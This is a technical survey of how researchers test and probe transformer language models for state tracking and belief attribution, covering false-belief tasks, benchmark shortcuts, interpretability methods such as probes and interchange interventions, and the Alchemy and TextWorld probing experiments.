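# Entity tracking, world-state tracking and belief attribution in transformer language models

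## Belief attribution, state tracking and how researchers look for them inside a model

Belief attribution is saying or predicting what a person believes, including when the belief is false. State tracking is keeping up with the current state of a described world as events change it. Language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, appear to do both. Both are needed to follow a story in which Nadia puts her keys in the drawer and goes out, and Tom moves them to the bowl before she comes home. The keys are now in the bowl, but Nadia probably still believes they are in the drawer.

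Suppose Nadia leaves while the keys are in the drawer, and Tom then moves them to the bowl. Saying where the keys are now calls for state tracking, because Tom changed their location. This is usually called entity tracking when the state belongs to named things and their places in a text. Saying where Nadia thinks the keys are calls for belief attribution, because she still thinks they are in the drawer. However, a reader who kept a log of events could also answer "the drawer" without any notion of belief, by looking up where the keys were when Nadia left.

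Researchers have not settled whether a language model answers the belief question with a separate ability or with the same one it uses to answer the reality question. This matters to anyone who wants a capable AI system without models of people, as some safety researchers do, because it might be possible to remove a separate ability without harming state tracking, whereas removing a shared one would remove state tracking too. The weak version of the claim that the two abilities are one is that belief attribution needs state tracking as input, and the strong version is that belief attribution is nothing beyond state tracking.

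### Origin of the false-belief task

Nadia's story is a false-belief task, in which something changes without a character seeing it and the test subject is asked what that character thinks. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard form in 1983. A boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while Maxi is out playing, his mother moves it to a green one. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that when children were asked where Maxi would look, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. According to Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, understanding a wrong belief requires explicitly representing its wrongness in relation to one's own knowledge.

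Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the task its best-known form, with two dolls named Sally and Anne, and found that autistic children had more trouble with it than other children of the same mental age. The task became the main test of theory of mind, the broader capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states. But Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that a child also has to follow the events and remember both locations to pass. The Sally-Anne test includes questions about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning to check this state tracking, since a child who gets them wrong may not have followed the story.

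### Why a correct answer proves little

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tasks at about the level of nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) slightly changed Kosinski's stories to remove the false belief. In one story Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag. When Ullman made the bag transparent, "chocolate" still got 95%. It got 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman thought such failures should outweigh the successes, just as a machine that gets a hundred small products right and then fails on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply.

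A few months later, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's changes into a larger test set in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) GPT-4 got 97.5% on the standard stories about a moved object, but 0% on versions where the containers were transparent or the object lay on them instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, got around 70% on these altered stories. Shapira and colleagues suspected a bias in the training text, because people seldom write down the obvious and stories with this plot usually end with someone being mistaken.

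Some of the failures may come from the world model, the internal representation of the situation a text describes, rather than from belief attribution itself. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Stating this inference explicitly corrected many of the errors, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

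Much of this no longer holds for newer models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories modelled on Ullman's. A Claude model with reasoning switched on got full marks on most of them. The exceptions were again the transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on". Of the five systems tested, only GPT-5 scored anything on these, and it got only half marks, on the containers. In its reasoning summary for one "on" story, the Claude model called the problem a classic false-belief task and gave the answer that would fit one. Each change was tested with a single story, so the results show what such errors look like but are weak evidence of how often they happen.

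The test sets have a related weakness. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, audited eight theory-of-mind benchmarks and found shortcuts in four. One of them, Hi-ToM, asks nested questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. Always naming the place where the object was when the outermost character left the scene answers 95% of them correctly. Training on benchmarks with shortcuts teaches a model little beyond the shortcuts. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on another of the four rose from 62% to about 95% on that benchmark but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM. They also found that questions reducible to state tracking were especially prone to shortcuts. In Nadia's story, the Hi-ToM rule gives "the drawer" and is hardly a shortcut, because she believes the keys are where they were when she left. Scores on stories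 like hers therefore can't distinguish a model that applies the rule from one that attributes a belief.

The choice of verb in a question can change the models' answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 192 variants of a dozen stories. When the question asked where a character "thinks" an object is, rather than where the character "goes to get" it, the models did better if the character had missed the object being moved and worse if the character had watched. The word "thinks" seems to push answers away from the object's actual location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that learned patterns interfere with whatever understanding of belief the models have, not as proof that they have none.

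The strongest models look more capable on tests that drop the Sally-Anne plot. In a game from *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two instances of a model each pick one of four words and try to match without communicating. When only one of them knew the other's profession, Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected nearly every time. Most of the other 13 models did so in 20 to 30% of games, largely because the better-informed player did not allow for its partner's ignorance. A memorised plot doesn't explain Gemini's result, but behaviour alone doesn't show what mechanism produced it. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) argues that when accuracy rises with elaborate prompting methods, the final answer does not reveal whether parsing, state tracking or reasoning about beliefs improved. To find out, researchers have to look at the network's internal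 activity.

### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective is called next-token prediction, and it isn't specific to keys or beliefs. An experimenter can put the belief question to a model by adding "Nadia thinks the keys are in the" to the story and comparing the probabilities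 of "drawer" and "bowl".

A layer does not overwrite the vectors it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position as it enters layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of the attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Because layers add to it, what layer 10 adds is still available to layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it.

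Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one, and where the query and key match closely (a high dot product), it copies some of the earlier position's content forward. Information only moves forward through the text, so the vector at "bowl" can include the fact that Tom moved the keys there, but nothing about a question that comes later. The model therefore has to store what it may need at the story's tokens before it reaches the question, and retrieve it afterwards.

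### Probes, interventions, circuits and ablations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's internal activations. For the keys story, they would collect the vectors at the last token of a few thousand similar stories and train the probe to tell from them whether the keys are in the drawer or the bowl. If the probe also works on new stories, the information is present at that position, but the model may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also work out the fact from simpler information in the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers never settled how simple a probe has to be. In every story built like Nadia's, the place where she believes the keys are is also the place the text mentions first, so a probe that seems to read her belief may be reading the order of mention.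 Researchers can test for this with stories in which she watches Tom move the keys, so that she believes they are in the place mentioned second.

An interchange intervention replaces some of the network's activations on one input with its activations on another, to test whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose the model also processes a story in which Nadia leaves her keys in a cupboard. The experimenter copies the vector at one token and one layer from the cupboard story into the model's run on the drawer story. If the answer to the belief question changes from "drawer" to "cupboard", the copied vector carried information the answer depends on, which no probe can establish.

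A whole vector carries many things at once, so researchers often swap only a subspace, a small set of directions in activation space, and they find the subspace by training. In the most common version an orthogonal matrix $W$ rotates both vectors, the chosen coordinates change places, and the inverse rotation restores the original form:

$$h' = W^{\top}\left(P\,W h_{\text{cupboard}} + (I-P)\,W h_{\text{drawer}}\right)$$

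The matrix $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$ so that the model's answers after a swap match those of a proposed algorithm, such as "look up the place where this person last saw the object". The share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A weakness of this procedure is that it searches for whatever swap gives the desired answers. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, rather than only a rotation, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. In their experiments, a flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm about who gave what to whom, even in untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. A good score with a linear subspace is therefore much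 stronger evidence, though it rests on the assumption that the network stores the relevant facts linearly, and there is evidence that it does not always do so. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses linear subspaces and also reports what happens when the whole vector is swapped, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the fitting.

Circuit tracing follows a piece of information through the network and records which components pass it on. In the keys story, it would show which heads bring the word "drawer" to the final position and at which layer. Researchers can trace a circuit by repeating interchange interventions token by token and layer by layer, and Prakash and colleagues began their study with a coarse map of this kind. Their map shows the route for 80 stories with a fixed structure, all of which the model had answered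 correctly, and information in a differently worded story might take another route. The map also doesn't show what a vector represents. Reading a certain vector as "what Nadia believes" rather than "where the keys were when Nadia left" is an interpretation, and researchers can test it only with stories in which the two differ.

Ablation means disabling a component and measuring what the model can no longer do. If disabling a certain head leaves the model still saying that the keys are in the bowl but no longer predicting that Nadia will look in the drawer, this suggests that the head is part of belief attribution, but it may not be. Later layers were trained with that head's output present, so removing it gives them unfamiliar input, which can disrupt answers unrelated to the head's normal function. Replacing the output with its average over many texts, instead of with zero, reduces this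 problem but doesn't eliminate it. Ablation can also make an important head appear unimportant when other components compensate for its loss.

Belief questions are often harder for a model than reality questions, and harder questions tend to fail first under any damage. If removing a set of heads ruins only the belief answers, difficulty may therefore explain the result. An experimenter should compare it with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, and should also look for an ablation that ruins the reality answers but leaves the belief answers intact.

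## Why predicting text may require tracking what people believe

Next-token prediction isn't specific to beliefs, so a model that learns to attribute them must do so because of something in the text. Training lowers the loss, which at each token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. That token often depends on the situation the text describes. After Tom moves the keys from the drawer to the bowl, for example, "Tom took the keys out of the" continues with "bowl". A model that has lost track of the keys and gives each place a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit on that word, compared with 0.15 bits for a model that gives "bowl" a probability of 0.9. Networks trained only on lists of game moves learn to represent the board, which supports the claim that training on prediction can lead a model to track the situation behind the text.

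What characters say and do, however, depends on what they believe about the situation. Suppose Nadia thinks her keys are in the drawer, but they are somewhere else. The text "Nadia came home and looked for her keys in the" then continues with "drawer". A model that puts 90% on the keys' real location has a loss of at least 3.3 bits on that word, which is worse than guessing evenly between the two locations. A model that predicts stories and dialogue therefore benefits from tracking both the facts and what each character believes them to be.

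### The beliefs of writers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made a similar argument about the people who write the text. In his account, a writer forms an intention to communicate based on beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, then produces an utterance. The training data contain only the utterances, but if an article begins by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the rest requires some estimate of what else the writer believes. Andreas claimed that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of writers and the people they mention, and that these representations influence what the models write.

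Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no labels for the authors. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial activations to their average over articles by the first type, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type. Each article had a single author, so inferring the author's type improved the network's predictions even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent.

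This doesn't yet cover a case like Nadia's, because the author's beliefs stay fixed throughout an article, whereas hers change with what she sees. Andreas's evidence about characters was mainly sample completions from GPT-3. In one, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is a physicist, the model has her predict that they fall at the same rate, and if she has never seen the demonstration, it has her predict that the bowling ball lands first. Physicists and novices differ in stable ways that a model could pick up from word associations, so the example doesn't show that a model updates a character's beliefs as a story unfolds. Andreas described the evidence as covering narrow slices of belief and desire, not general-purpose representations.

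### What a good predictor has to keep

Statistics has a name for what an ideal predictor must retain. A sufficient statistic is a summary $s$ of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = P(\text{future} \mid s(\text{past}))$$

Suppose a process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know the process's current position in the cycle gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the process then produces a 1, the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If it produces another 1, the fixed 0 must come next. The probabilities over positions are a sufficient statistic for predicting later bits, so the observer can forget the bits already seen.

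Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers learn such summaries. They call the summary a "belief state", meaning the predictor's own uncertainty about the process rather than a character's beliefs. They trained small transformers on the output of simple processes and looked in the residual stream for the correct probabilities of the hidden states. For one process with three hidden states, these probabilities form a fractal when plotted, and a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced it. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the labels.

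A second process is more relevant to stories, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions only loosely ($R^2 = 0.31$). Similarly, Nadia's belief about the keys may not affect any word until she comes home, but a sufficient statistic for her story has to include both that belief and the keys' real location. However, these processes are tiny and the transformers saw nothing else in training, so a model trained on ordinary text may fall well short of this ideal.

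### Beliefs as a larger table

The simplest summary of a described world is a table that gives each object a value, such as its place. Write $W_t(o)$ for the value of object $o$ after event $t$. If the event gives object $o^*$ the new value $v$, then

$$W_t(o) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } o = o^* \\ W_{t-1}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

First-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world rather than about other beliefs, fit in a second table with one entry for each pair of a character $c$ and an object $o$. It has the same update rule with one more condition:

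$$B_t(c,o) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } o = o^* \text{ and } c \text{ perceives event } t \\ B_{t-1}(c,o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Nadia and Tom are in the hall, with the keys in a closed drawer and a letter on the table. Nadia puts the letter on the shelf while Tom watches. She goes out, and Tom moves the keys to a bowl in the kitchen. After Tom goes into the garden, Nadia comes home and puts the letter in her bag without entering the kitchen.

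| Event | Perceived by | World: keys | World: letter | Nadia: keys | Nadia: letter | Tom: keys | Tom: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | both | drawer | table | drawer | table | drawer | table |
| 1. Nadia puts the letter on the shelf | both | drawer | shelf | drawer | shelf | drawer | shelf |
| 2. Tom moves the keys to the bowl | Tom | bowl | shelf | drawer | shelf | bowl | shelf |
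| 3. Nadia puts the letter in her bag | Nadia | bowl | bag | drawer | bag | bowl | shelf |

At the end, each of them is wrong about one object. Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer and the letter is in her bag, but they were never in those places at the same time. A model therefore can't answer every question about her beliefs from a single earlier state of the world, such as the one when she left. It has to find the last location she perceived for each object.

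The hard part of tracking beliefs is deciding who perceives what. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) formalised the Sally-Anne story in a logic of knowledge and action. His first version wrote Sally's ignorance into the event of moving the marble, which gave the right answer for the usual story but also gave her a false belief when she never left the room. He corrected this by making her perception depend on whether she is present when the marble is moved. Her location is part of the state of the world, so updating her beliefs correctly requires tracking that state.

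Working out what a character believes can also take common sense. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar et al., 2023) describes a story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. The official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. 80% of people agreed when the object was a hat and the container was a box, but only 20% did when the object was an apple and the container was a pantry, presumably because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the move.

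Sclar and colleagues also built the tables outside the model, as graphs. Their program, SymbolicToM, goes through a story sentence by sentence, updates a graph of the true state, works out who witnessed the change, and updates only the witnesses' graphs. It also accounts for what a character sees on entering a room, which the simple rule above leaves out. To find out where Bob will look for some celery, the program gives a language model only the sentences recorded in Bob's graph, along with the question "Where is the celery?" This raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model by 38 percentage points, to 92%, on ToMi, a set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories. Removing the events a character missed can thus turn a belief question into an ordinary state-tracking question. The size of the improvement suggests that GPT-3 was not doing this reliably by itself.

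With $n$ objects and $k$ characters, the world table has $n$ entries and the belief table has $nk$, for a total of $n(1+k)$. The example has $2 \times 3 = 6$ entries. Beliefs about beliefs need more entries. What Tom thinks Nadia thinks about the keys changes only when both of them witness an event, so after Tom moves the keys, that entry is still "drawer". Excluding people's beliefs about their own beliefs, this second level adds $nk(k-1)$ entries, and each further level adds $k-1$ times as many as the one before. Ten objects and five characters need 60 entries for the facts and first-level beliefs, 260 with the second level and 1,060 with the third. Most of these entries agree with the facts, so a model could save space by storing only the exceptions, or by storing events with their witnesses and working out beliefs when needed. Experiments on language models' activations are needed to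 test whether they keep anything like these tables.

Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, apply the reduction literally. They treat a character's belief about an apple as another object, alongside the apple itself, and measure a task's difficulty by how many state changes a solver must track, giving less weight to objects irrelevant to the question. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* argues against this that the number of states depends on the solver's background knowledge. A person whose knowledge lets them see several shapes in a painting as a single thing has less to track than someone without it. The formula $n(1+k)$ therefore gives the growth of the table once the objects are fixed, but not the number of objects a story contains for a given model.

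### Weak, middle and strong claims

The weak claim is that belief attribution needs state tracking as input. The table nearly guarantees this for the task itself, since belief entries take their values from events in the world and the perception condition depends on where the characters are. A particular model might still answer from surface cues. The weak claim would be false of a model if, in stories where no cue gives the answer away, damaging the model ruined its answers about where things are but not its answers about beliefs. The claim would be supported if belief answers always failed along with the reality answers they depend on.

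The middle claim, which is about the network as well as the task, is that belief attribution uses the same components as state tracking. The components that store and retrieve "bowl" as the keys' location would also store and retrieve "drawer" as the place where Nadia thinks they are. Interchange interventions could support this claim if swapping the contents of one subspace changed the answers to questions about both reality and belief as predicted. Finding two separate sets of components would count against it, especially if disabling one set ruined only belief answers and disabling the other ruined only reality answers. The claim allows for some additional components, such as one that determines who saw an event. If belief attribution and state tracking share components, belief attribution would be harder to remove, though how much harder depends on the additional components.

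The strong claim is that belief attribution is just state tracking, with no part specific to minds. It would be supported if every component a model uses to answer questions about beliefs did the same job in questions about things without minds, such as what a photograph shows if it was taken before an object was moved. A component that mattered only for beliefs would refute it. Whether the claim holds depends largely on how the network implements the perception condition. If the network applies one general rule, "change this record only if the event reached it", to both people and cameras, the condition is ordinary state tracking. If it uses knowledge of what people notice and infer, the strong claim is false even if all the values are stored in one place.

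### What the table leaves out

In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) proposed something like the table to explain how infants, chimpanzees or scrub-jays might keep track of others' beliefs without having the concept of belief. Their version uses "registration", a relation between an individual, an object and the place where that individual most recently encountered it. Registration alone doesn't predict behaviour, so they added that actions have goals, and that someone whose goal involves an object will act as if it were where they register it. Similarly, the table lists "drawer" for Nadia's keys but doesn't record that she wants them, or that she will open the drawer if she does.

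The table also fails for mistakes about identity. Suppose Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly is Samantha. A table of objects has one entry for this person, so it records Mitch as believing that Samantha is in Baltimore, which doesn't explain why he keeps searching for her. A text model might avoid this by keeping entries for names instead of people, but it would then have to record who knows that the two names refer to the same person. The table also has no entries for things that don't exist, so it can't record beliefs about them, such as Nadia's mistaken belief that a burglar is upstairs.

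The update rule also omits inference from behaviour, because it derives beliefs only from events. If a story opens with Nadia searching the drawer for her keys, readers conclude that she thinks they are there, although they have seen no event that would fill in the entry for her belief.

Spaulding (2013), in *Commentary on "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, doubted that registration differs from a behavioural rule such as "people look for things where they left them". Registration relates agents, objects and places, and someone who thinks animals merely follow rules about behaviour could accept all of that. If she is right, a model could implement the table perfectly and answer every question about Nadia's keys without representing anything that should be called a belief. A defender of the strong claim might welcome this, but others will conclude that the table covers only the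 easy part of belief attribution.

There is evidence that a language model can identify a character's belief but fail to use it when predicting what the character will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open-weight models on SimpleToM, which asks about a character's mental state, what the character will do, and how to judge the action. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50%, and the model must have favoured the wrong action. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. The gap between mental-state and behaviour scores varied considerably between models and benchmarks, and on one benchmark it was slightly reversed.

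### How far prediction actually leads

Tracking beliefs would lower the loss, but training won't necessarily produce a model that does it. A network has limited capacity, and training favours whatever reduces the loss most across all the text. Suppose that correctly tracking someone's false belief lowers the loss by 3 bits on one word, but such words occur once in 100,000 tokens. The average reduction is then 0.00003 bits per token. Sclar and colleagues note that natural stories seldom make reasoning about beliefs explicit, which would make it harder to learn.

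A language model may get much of the benefit of tracking beliefs from simpler cues. Butterfill and Apperly compare this to avoiding toxic food, which an animal can do fairly well by smell, without any notion of toxicity. In text, the word "thinks" and the order in which a story mentions places could serve as such cues.

Trott, Jones and colleagues designed a test to control for such cues in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). They wrote 12 new stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, and made 16 versions of each, for 192 passages. The versions varied whether the first character saw the move, which place the text mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence had the character "think" the object was somewhere or "go to get" it. Every passage mentioned both places twice. In 74.5% of passages, GPT-3 gave the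 higher probability to the place that matched the character's belief. People, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7% of the time.

Trott and colleagues kept 613 of 1,156 participants and excluded most of the others for failing to say where the object really was at the beginning and the end. Those questions test state tracking, so the human accuracy of 82.7% is for people who had followed the events. GPT-3 answered both questions correctly on 86% of items. When the researchers removed only answers that named neither place, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. They considered this lower figure less reliable because many of the excluded answers suggested inattention.

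Testing whether GPT-3's probabilities account for the human answers is more informative. If people relied only on the language statistics GPT-3 had learned, then whether the character saw the move should not help predict their answers once a statistical model includes GPT-3's probabilities. It helped a great deal ($\chi^2(1) = 30.4$, $p < 0.001$). The order in which the story mentioned the places also influenced GPT-3, which was more likely to give the object's original place if that place came first.

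In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) extended the test from one model to 41 open-weight models from five families, using the same passages and human answers. Only 14 (34%) reliably shifted their probabilities according to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the best result was again 74.5%, from models with 13 billion parameters. None of the 41 models accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

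The word "thinks" pushed people's and models' answers away from the object's actual location, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found, and it did so by similar amounts. The human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models' range. Language statistics can therefore in principle account for the human response to this word, but in these models they don't account for the human response to what the character saw. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often comes before uncertain or false claims, an association a model can learn from usage, whereas responding to what the character saw may require representing the situation and each character's view of it. This fits the concern that models may rely on simpler cues.

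A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy. A supplementary test covered seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen, but their accuracy still ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. The study left out the strongest closed models, so the gap it found between models and people may not apply to them. One would expect gradual improvement with size if tracking beliefs lowers the loss, but by so little that smaller models learn other things first.

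## Situations decoded from text models: the Alchemy and TextWorld experiments

If training on prediction leads a model to keep something like a record of the state of the world, a probe should be able to recover that state from the model's activations. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested this on two transformers trained on ordinary text. They were responding to critics who argued that a system trained only on text can't represent meaning. In their opening example, a chest contains only a key. The sentence "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty, so nobody in the story can then take an apple out of it. They asked whether the model's activations represent the chest as empty.

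### Two small worlds

Alchemy is a set of texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists the initial contents of every beaker, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first beaker has 1 unit of green, the second 2 of red and the third 3 of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into beaker 1 and mix. A reader must infer that the third beaker is now empty and the first holds four units. Because the text gives all the initial contents, every later state can be worked out exactly.

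TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Li and colleagues used 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from 9 other worlds for testing. The room layout was always the same, but the objects varied. A transcript may not reveal every fact, such as whether an old key fits a door the player hasn't tried, so each proposition about a TextWorld game is true, false or unknown.

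The models were BART, with 139 million parameters, and T5, with 220 million. Both have an encoder, which reads the whole input with attention in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the continuation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models on the transcripts to write the next instruction in Alchemy, or the next action and the game's response in TextWorld. This training used no labels for the state of the world. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe on its output.

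To find out what the encoder holds about beaker $b$, the probe uses the vectors at the words that first describe that beaker. The encoder has read the later instructions too, so these vectors can reflect them. Their average is $z_b$. Each possible answer, such as "the second beaker has 3 red", also goes through the encoder as a sentence, which gives a vector $e_{b,v,c}$ for amount $v$ and colour $c$. The probe learns a matrix $A$ and a vector $k$, and picks the answer with the highest dot product:

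$$(\hat v, \hat c) = \arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{b,v,c} \cdot (A z_b + k)$$

The TextWorld probe works similarly but labels each proposition as true, false or unknown. Li and colleagues chose these simple probes so that the probes themselves could not compute the effects of the instructions.

### What the probe recovered

The table shows the percentage of beakers or TextWorld entities for which the probe got every proposition right, and the percentage of whole situations with no mistakes.

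| | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: situations | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned only (best model) | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights (best model) | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
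| Rule: nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Rule: most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The 75.5% for beakers is only 12.8 points above the 62.7% from a rule that ignores the instructions, and a network with random weights does roughly as well as that rule. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) cites later work that attributed most of the accuracy to trivial cases. Li and colleagues' own error analysis, done on BART, supports this. The probe was wrong on 13.3% of the beakers that no instruction had changed, but on 44.6% of those that had changed. Its wrong answers were either the beaker's initial contents or, more often, "empty".

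Even so, the probe was right for 55% of the changed beakers, where the "nothing has changed" rule is always wrong. Some of that may be because the probe favours "empty", which is often correct after a beaker has been drained. The scores for whole situations are harder to dismiss. In TextWorld, T5 scored 53.8%, compared with 11.3% for random weights. The Alchemy scores are low mainly because all seven beakers must be right. If each were right 75.5% of the time independently, all seven would be right only 14% of the time.

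The linear probe may also miss information that the encoder vectors contain. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final situation from the same vectors, it got 53.5% of Alchemy situations exactly right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder can do some of the tracking itself, but with a randomly initialised encoder it got 0%. So pretraining and fine-tuning put something useful into the vectors, though the decoder's score doesn't show how much of the final situation the encoder had already computed.

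The table suggests that pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning, which could have taught the models to track beakers specifically. Without fine-tuning, T5 scored only 1.4 points lower on beakers and 2.6 lower on TextWorld entities, although it lost more on whole situations. Models fine-tuned without pretraining did little better than models with random weights on whole situations, and slightly worse on beakers. This supports the claim that general text teaches some state tracking, at least for worlds this simple. It doesn't rule out learning state tracking from game transcripts alone, because a few thousand transcripts are very little training data for a transformer.

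### Where the state is stored

Li and colleagues also trained probes on single tokens. In Alchemy, the most informative token about a beaker's state was the colour word in that beaker's own description. Probes on the words describing other beakers were barely more accurate than always guessing the most frequent state, which is right 32.4% of the time. The encoder thus seems to store each beaker's current contents in its representations of the words that introduced that beaker.

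In TextWorld, information about an object was much less confined to mentions of that object. When Li and colleagues decoded the state of one object from mentions of another, such as whether the chest was open from the words "old key", T5's accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Either the encoder spreads information across all the objects in a game, or the state of one object makes the state of another easy to guess.

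In Alchemy, the vectors at a beaker's first description can reflect later instructions because the encoder reads in both directions. This isn't possible in forward-only models, which include most current language models. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a running record of the whole situation at the final token of a forward-only model. They didn't find one, although they could decode the contents of the queried box. Li and colleagues' result therefore shows that a text model can hold an updated situation in its activations, but not that models like GPT store it in the same way.

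### Editing the situation

Li and colleagues also ran an intervention to test whether the models use this information. They took two texts with the same seven beakers. The last instruction empties beaker A in the first text and beaker B in the second. They ran both texts through the encoder, then replaced the first text's vectors for beaker B with the second text's. No text had produced this mixture of vectors, but if the vectors hold the state of each beaker, the decoder should now treat both A and B as empty and write an instruction that uses neither.

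With the mixed vectors, 75.4% of T5's instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the original vectors from the two texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. These models had been fine-tuned on instructions generated from templates so that a program could check their output.

This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the decoder's output depends on the encoder's vectors for each beaker. It doesn't show what those vectors represent. In both texts, the empty beaker was also the one used in the last instruction, so the swap might have transferred "just used" rather than "empty". Texts that drain only part of a beaker would distinguish these explanations, since a half-full beaker can still be poured. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the result tentative evidence for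 an approximate representation, which seems about right.

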